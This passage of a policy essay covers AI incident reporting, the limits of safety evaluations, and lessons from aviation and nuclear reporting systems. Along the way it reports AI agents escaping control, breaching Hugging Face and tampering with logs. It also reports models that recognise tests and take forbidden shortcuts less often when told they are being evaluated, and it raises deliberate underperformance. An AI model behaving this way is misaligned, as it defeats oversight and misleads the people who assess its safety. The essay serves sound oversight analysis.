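The number of extra reports depends partly on how officials count incidents. The Hugging Face breach could produce one report if they count by cause, or 700 if they count by agent. Any sensible rule would group events with a common cause.

OpenAI's 19 published cases allow a rough estimate of officials' workload. If they represented half a year of control incidents, and six large developers each had a similar number, officials would receive 19 × 2 × 6 = 228 reports a year, or slightly less than one each working day. A small office could manage that. The estimate may be too low, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and may not have found them all.

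The government evaluator's results imply a higher figure. Ten incidents in 122 runs is a rate of about 8%, so a developer that ran 5,000 similar tests a year would have roughly 410 incidents before grouping. The tests were demanding hacking tasks in which agents reached the live internet, and most of a developer's work would probably produce incidents at a lower rate. The rate should also fall as developers improve their controls, although the number of agents is growing quickly.

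Near misses would add far more reports, because nearly any blocked attempt by an agent to do something forbidden creates some foreseeable risk that a later attempt will succeed. A developer could send a periodic count with a few detailed examples, and report separately when a new kind of attempt appeared or when a control stopped the agent only by luck. Mandatory reporting of control incidents therefore seems manageable now, but extending it to near misses would first require careful rules for grouping them.

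GovAI recommends seven changes. The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, they would have made the law cover nearly every case described here. State law does not exclude internal use today, but its harm and deception conditions rule out most incidents that occur there.

The other changes are about learning from an incident once someone has reported it:

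- An independent body would investigate sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It could have examined the safeguards and management decisions that METR and Redwood agreed to leave alone.
- More reliable attribution would help victims find out whose agent had attacked them. Hugging Face had to wait until OpenAI recognised its own agents.
- Developers would have to preserve specified data. This is especially important when agents tamper with logs.
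- Governments would try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers would have to plan repairs, officials would check that they made them, and other companies would learn the lessons.

These changes would take more work per incident than a short report does. METR and Redwood's analysis of a single week ran to 91 pages. An investigator could not do that 228 times a year and would have to choose a few cases.

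California could adopt part of a wider definition without passing a new law. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal guidance whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then comply with that guidance instead, and would violate state law by breaking it. The October guidance might not qualify, because it is voluntary and does not mention model theft. Even if the office designated it, the wider definition would bind only developers that chose to follow it.

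## Can evaluations tell a government whether a model is dangerous?

Unlike incident reports, evaluations can reveal a danger before anything goes wrong, but officials need to know how far to trust the results. A model fails a safety test if it shows the dangerous ability or behaviour the testers were looking for, and passes if it doesn't.

### From a threat to a decision

A test for a dangerous capability begins with a description of the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

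A badly chosen threshold can miss a danger. A model that can't replace an expert might still help a mediocre team develop a new weapon much faster, and neither threshold clearly covers that. A threshold can also be so low that a textbook would meet it, which makes a safe model look dangerous. Companies sometimes change their thresholds too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research, so an official comparing two passes has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

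Testers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they use exam questions, simulated computer networks or safer laboratory work instead. These substitutes often make a model look more capable than it is. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code that had passed a standard programming test. METR (2025) found that an agent's code often passed every automatic check but very rarely passed a manual review. In a test for danger, the same error would make a safe model look dangerous. Testers can also make a dangerous model look safe by leaving out the part of the work where the model helps most, such as working out why an experiment failed.

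A test also has to measure the most a model can do, so testers give it tools, time and computing power, and often switch off its safeguards. A dangerous model will look safe if the testers try less hard than a determined attacker would, or if it deliberately underperforms. Technical problems can have the same effect. Expert teams that tried out Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic reported significant operational issues, which the company attributed partly to the surrounding products and tools, according to extracts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A safe model can also look dangerous if experts guide it past obstacles that would have stopped a real attacker.

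Next, the testers compare the score with the threshold. This works only if the test can distinguish between models near the threshold, and many tests are now too easy for the best models. METR measures a model's software ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had nearly reached the upper limit of what the test could measure. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, that result could not have shown whether the model was over it.

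Finally, the company decides what to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the unguarded model can't show what a user could get out of the guarded one, so the safeguards need their own tests. Safeguards can also be too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version of Fable by about 85% because they had stopped too many harmless requests.

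### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose testers run a system 300 times and it never does what they are worried about. If it has a probability *p* of failing on each use, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the testers set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994,

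or about 1%. Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials.

If people use the system a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials aren't enough to show it. A system that fails once in every thousand uses would get through 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time, and then fail about 1,000 times a day in use. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. That is possible for short conversations run by a computer, but not for laboratory experiments.

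Whether 10,000 failures matter depends on the kind of failure. A government could tolerate 10,000 rude answers a day, but not one answer that enabled someone to make a biological weapon. Most safeguard failures would do no harm, because few people who got a dangerous answer would want to use it or know how to.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent, which they rarely are. The 300 trials might consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, with the model behaving almost identically each time a scenario is repeated. The testers would then have only about 30 independent results, and the highest plausible failure rate would be 9.5% instead of 1%. Failures in real use are also not independent, because someone who finds a way around a safeguard can repeat it and share it with others.

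It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An attacker searches for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. If only one phrasing in ten million defeats a safeguard, random trials will almost never find it, but an attacker with a good search method may find it in an afternoon. Running more random trials won't solve this, so testers also need skilled people or other AI models to try to break the system.

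### Models that recognise tests

Realistic tests are getting harder to build because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. METR's researchers Girit, Hariharan and Shor studied 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability. According to METR's November 2026 summary, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Such a model could behave well when testers are watching for misconduct and still show its full ability elsewhere.

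Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of the company's automated audits, and a second model scored each one. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

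A small experiment gives a rough idea of how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when a sentence added to the instructions identified the environment as a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. The model may also have read the added sentence as an instruction to be careful.

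If the effect were that large in general, it would undermine the calculation above. A model that misbehaves about one-fifth as often when it recognises a test could go 300 trials without a failure and still misbehave in up to about 5% of real uses.

Recognising a test may make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, gave models goals that conflicted with their tasks, then placed tempting opportunities for sabotage in real software projects. Models that recognised the test usually misbehaved less, but some still took the opportunity. A model might do so because it has concluded that the situation is fake and nobody can be hurt, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

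### The biology trial

The best public test of whether AI helps people with dangerous laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience. In the trial, 76 participants could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

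Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so an official who had seen only those scores would have expected a large advantage for the group with AI. The participants had trouble getting accurate answers, and on one task the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

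Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had not originally planned this analysis but needed it because so few people had finished.

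The trial therefore makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. With only nine successes in all, even the main comparison is compatible with AI making completion 2.6 times as likely. The trial also measured the average effect on novices, while a government may worry more about a trained biologist or an unusually persistent amateur.

The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor ten weeks later, so a trial of this length would barely have finished before the model it tested was out of date. Governments could still use occasional trials to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

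### The biology threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts. It had asked teams of experts to work with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two research problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth elements. Graders had then scored the teams' reports.

Some of the results look alarming. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had assessed about six weeks earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the time available without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were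 new or which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews the safety documents of new models, agreed with Anthropic's decision but criticised how the company had reached it. He wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. He also expected somebody to work around the models' weaknesses one day and cause a sudden jump in danger, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

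The feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision, because a plan that experts consider unworkable poses little threat. But Mowshowitz's question remains open. Unless a company says beforehand which result would count as a fail, an official can't tell whether the model passed or the company reinterpreted the result. A company could train a model to score just below a fixed threshold, but an independent tester could guard against this by keeping the threshold and the tasks confidential.

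### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies also test whether AI is speeding up their own research. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than regulators expect, and test results would go out of date sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. A model reaches it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

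METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside test of such a threshold so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

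METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

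The measurement can't show whether progress has doubled, because a factor of 2 lies well inside the confidence interval, so somebody has to decide what to do when the result is uncertain. If a company must act only once it is sure it has crossed the threshold, it could continue for months. A rule that required action as soon as crossing was plausible would apply earlier.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2 that Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97,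 and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 still described the acceleration as in line with current trends and cited findings from METR's own tests that were consistent with this. In early November, the week METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

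METR had already found fault with Anthropic's evidence on the subject in May, when it wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the acceleration. They also included its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted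 material.

Anthropic explained that the removed details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to every competitor. Withholding the details also suits Anthropic commercially. The company had faced a similar problem before, when it attributed an earlier jump in capability to human researchers. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it called its interviews with those researchers both its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

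Anthropic could give officials the full assessment in confidence, so a government doesn't have to rely on the public version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand that assessment. The American transparency reports would not supply the missing information, because they leave out internal models. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once the data included recent internal models.

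### Who does the testing

Developers have the best access to their models but also the most to lose from a bad result. Outside reviewers have less to lose, but often see only what the company shows them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", so some of its confidence depended on OpenAI's honesty. Anthropic gave METR more material for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

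The terms of these reviews vary widely. Anthropic could have redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not the underlying facts. A regulator who hears that an outside body has reviewed a model should therefore ask what that body saw and who controlled publication.

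Governments also have their own testers. Britain and the United States announced the first two government institutes around the time of an international AI safety summit in November 2023. They are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. In late 2024, they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British institute also tested Mythos 5.2. Both institutes at first relied on developers' voluntary cooperation.

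Government testers earn nothing from a model's release, and they can consult weapons specialists who are not allowed to share what they know with a company. They can also compare several developers' models under the same conditions. But a government may want its own country's companies to succeed. Its testers can lose control of a model, just as a company can. This happened during the government evaluator's hacking tests, and the Hugging Face breach also began in a test.

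Official tests may be less independent of one another than they look, because few organisations have the skills to run them. METR works with the UK institute, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It has also carried out pilot assessments with five developers. These ties spread good methods quickly, but if METR's methods missed a danger, several official tests might miss it too.

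AI companies can also tailor their models to a widely known test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which companies adjust their investments to raise their test scores. When evaluators kept test material private, scores matched users' satisfaction better on most tests but worse on a few. The simulation is simple and meant only to suggest hypotheses, but it gives governments a reason to keep some of their tests secret.

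### What auditors need to see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the company as well as the model, including how it uses its models internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

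| Level | What the auditor can see and conclude | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; can mainly judge a particular system | Yes; the best of current practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
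| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines more of its systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Depending on the level, auditors might need access to a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. They could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the board and, in some cases, regulators.

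METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data on unreleased models. But it addressed a single question, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. The work still took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six developers would occupy about 13 people full-time. A government could easily afford to pay them, but it might not be able to find them.

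Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. They nevertheless acknowledge that no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by a developer, and that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. The auditors that leading developers have promised to hire by the end of December will face the same limits, and the value of their reports will depend on the access developers give them.

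### What a pass and a fail entitle a regulator to believe

When a model passes an evaluation, a regulator can believe that particular testers, with a certain amount of access and time, tried and failed to get a specific version of the model to do something dangerous. How reassuring this is depends on how often the same testers would catch a dangerous model. A developer could help measure that by training a model to hide a harmless ability and seeing whether the testers find it.

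A pass also applies only to the model and safeguards that the testers examined. New tools, more computing power or weaker safeguards can change the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and want each audit to state the conditions under which it stops being valid.

A fail is stronger evidence, but false alarms can be common when the danger is rare. Suppose that 5% of new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 80% of the time but also raises a false alarm for 20% of safe models. The chance that a model which fails is really dangerous is

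(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23,

or about 17%. If 30% of new models were dangerous, the figure would be 63%.

A 17% chance of helping somebody kill thousands of people would justify delaying a release while testers investigate. They can repeat the test with more realistic tasks, remove any help that an attacker would not have, and check whether the model complied only because it recognised the test. If the model still fails, the regulator knows that it has the dangerous ability, even if it passes other tests. The developer would then have to show, through further testing, that its safeguards can stop people from using that ability.

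## What incident reporting did for aviation and nuclear power

Tests before release will miss some dangers, so safety depends heavily on what people learn from the first incidents. Aviation and nuclear power have collected incident reports for about half a century, and supporters of the AI laws cite them more often than any other industry. Both are far safer than they were in the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

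### Two lessons that stayed inside a company

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

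Nuclear power had a similar warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that designed it wrote memos urging clearer instructions for operators, but those instructions never reached other plants. Eighteen months after the incident, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor from the same designer. That reactor had been running near full power, and about half its core melted.

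In both industries, someone noticed the first event, reported it within a company and understood it, but the lesson didn't reach the other people who needed it. Sharing such lessons is the step that the American AI laws support least.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report mistakes that it could punish them for. It set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and open to anyone involved in aviation.

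Pilots also get limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
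- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a good reason to file a report that week, though the protection does not cover deliberate entry.

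The aviation rule protects individuals, while most proposals for a safe harbour in AI would protect companies. AI engineers have no federal licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer than a regulator. Copying the aviation rule would therefore do little for them unless they were also protected from dismissal.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts with aviation experience screen it within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and eventually destroys the original. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

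The system now receives about 10,000 reports a month, and more than 2.3 million have been filed in all. It has sent over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for part of the taxiway. NASA cannot order such changes and relies on airports, airlines and the FAA to make them.

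Airlines run their own voluntary programmes alongside ASRS. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, an employee's report usually goes to a committee of company, union and FAA representatives, which can resolve a mistake without a penalty. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count at least eight voluntary programmes under the FAA, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and mechanics. Each group sees different problems, and several people may describe the same event from different positions.

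### Compulsory reports and independent investigators

Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board investigates. Its chair, Homendy (2026), describes it in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* as an independent federal agency that establishes the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. It can recommend changes but cannot impose them. Airlines and manufacturers help with its fact-finding, and they have less to fear from cooperating because federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

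Accident investigations outside the United States do not always lead to a published final report. International rules require countries to investigate accidents on their territory, or delegate the investigation, and publish a final report. But *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites figures showing that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had one. The airline, manufacturer and pilot associations that published the figure said this was partly because some countries lacked the capacity to investigate.

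Aviation also keeps some incident reports confidential, so the confidentiality of reports under the AI laws is not unusual. Europe's central repository holds roughly 2.3 million occurrences from 65 authorities, and the public cannot read the individual records. The important difference is that NASA employs analysts to turn confidential reports into warnings for others, and none of the state AI laws creates an equivalent.

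### What nuclear operators must tell the regulator and one another

A US nuclear operator must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within hours of a serious event. For many events, including less urgent ones, it must also send a written "licensee event report" within 60 days. Operators must report events such as an unexpected reactor shutdown or a safety system becoming unable to do its job, even if no one gets hurt. The written report must explain what happened, why, what the operator has done about it and whether anything similar has happened at the plant before.

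The NRC publishes these reports and sends notices to other plants that might share the problem. It also stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, so it does not rely solely on operators to notice problems. By comparison, the state AI laws require a "short and plain statement", mostly after somebody has been hurt, and the office that receives it has no inspectors inside the company.

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. INPO also studies incidents, tells all its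 members what to change and checks on later visits that they did.

In 1979, most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had less reason to resist inspecting one another so closely. Each also knew that another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that name.

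Even so, peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to replace the management, and the company's top executives left. INPO's confidential criticism was much more persuasive once the NRC had shown it would close a plant.

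Other institutions add to this pressure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet minimum requirements. An operator with poor practices could therefore face consequences long before an accident.

### How much safety did the reports produce?

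Flying has become much safer since ASRS opened. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–17. But airlines also gained more reliable engines, flight simulators and collision-avoidance systems over those years, and accident rates had already fallen steeply during the 1960s.

The TWA crash led to ASRS, but it also helped persuade the FAA to require ground-proximity warnings, which alert a crew about to fly into terrain. Both measures arrived within about 18 months of the crash, so comparing accident rates before and after cannot show how much each contributed to any improvement.

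Economic conditions may also affect airline safety. In *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, Stamolampros compared accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines with fuel prices, stock-market volatility, industrial growth and interest rates, and found a strong association with most of them. If an airline's safety record improves after it adopts a reporting programme, cheaper fuel could be part of the reason.

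NASA credits ASRS with "considerable" input into the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight. It also credits the system with a key role in training crews to work together and challenge a captain's mistakes. Reports plausibly led to better rules in both cases, but crashes also drove the changes, including a 1974 crash in which the crew had been chatting during the approach. NASA writes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

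A study of US commercial aviation by Gao and colleagues (2021) comes closer to testing the link. They analysed voluntary reports and accidents as two series over time. As Kolomiiets summarises their result, accidents "Granger-cause" voluntary reports. In its simplest form, the test fits an equation such as

reports now = *a* + *b* × (earlier reports) + *c* × (earlier accidents) + error.

If *c* differs reliably from zero, earlier accidents help predict how many reports people file, even after accounting for earlier reports. This may be because a crash reminds people why reporting matters. But it would not show whether reports prevent accidents. To show that, supporters would need evidence that more reports predict fewer accidents later, and even then a third factor, such as a better safety culture, could be causing both.

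A 2015 study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The study shows that a mostly voluntary system can capture nearly all events of one type.

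Bird strikes are an unusually easy case, though, because they often leave physical evidence and few people would blame the pilot. Kolomiiets also cites interviews with pilots operating in Greece, which found that fear of blame, stigma and career damage discouraged reporting. An AI developer whose agent escapes because a manager postponed a repair has more in common with these pilots than with those reporting bird strikes. The 91% reporting rate also does not measure how many collisions the reports prevented.

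The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded 210 voluntary reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the drop might reflect safer flying, the end of winter weather, or fewer people choosing to report. A fall in AI incident reports would be just as hard to interpret.

The content of reports provides better evidence that people can learn from them. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots and found that confidential reporting helped people learn. But opportunities to learn were often missing, especially when an incident resulted from a pilot's poor decision, which may be the most embarrassing kind to explain. The study supports confidentiality, but it measured learning, which does not always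 reduce crashes.

Britain started a confidential reporting system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. Researchers could use these different start dates to check whether each country's accident rate fell faster afterwards, but fatal airline accidents are too rare for this to work well. Suppose a country averages ten fatal accidents per decade, and a reporting system prevents three of them. If accidents happen independently, seven or fewer would occur by chance in about 22% of decades even without the system. A system could therefore save hundreds of lives without clearly changing the accident statistics.

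In nuclear power, as in aviation, reporting and safety improved together, but the record doesn't show how much of the safety improvement came from reporting. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO's inspections and the spread of lessons between plants probably helped. But after Three Mile Island the NRC also required better instruments, training and emergency plans, and operators gained decades of experience.

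### Davis-Besse in 2002

In early 2001, the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina reported dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC warned other plants and asked those most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. One of them was Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that in 1977 had come close to the kind of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island.

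Its owner wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring of 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water.

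For years, rust particles had clogged filters in the reactor building and boric acid had coated equipment, both signs of corrosion. The NRC had warned operators about this type of corrosion as early as 1988. But the owner had given the agency inaccurate information about its earlier inspections, and the NRC's assessments had rated the plant a good performer. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the decision to delay the shutdown.

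The reporting system had some value in this case, because without Oconee's report the plant might have kept running until the lining burst. But the NRC had mandatory reports, inspectors on site and the power to shut the plant, and it still left the reactor running with a hole in its lid. An AI regulator with none of these would be much more likely to miss something similar.

According to research cited by Kierans and colleagues, people in Japan's nuclear regulatory system strategically overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. More reports would not have helped much if officials overlooked what was in them.

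### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since 2001.

Investigators found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 390 a month. Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system "that FAA could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. According to Gizmodo, 85 of the encounters were serious, or about two a month, and the FAA reviewed near-collisions case by case. Someone who reviews each near-collision separately can conclude that each ended safely and miss the pattern.

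The FAA also had warnings from local air traffic staff and helicopter operators, who raised concerns about known conflict areas. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes how the agency failed to act on their recommendations. The Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems, and its safety staff did not know that helicopters routinely flew above their authorised altitude. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations.

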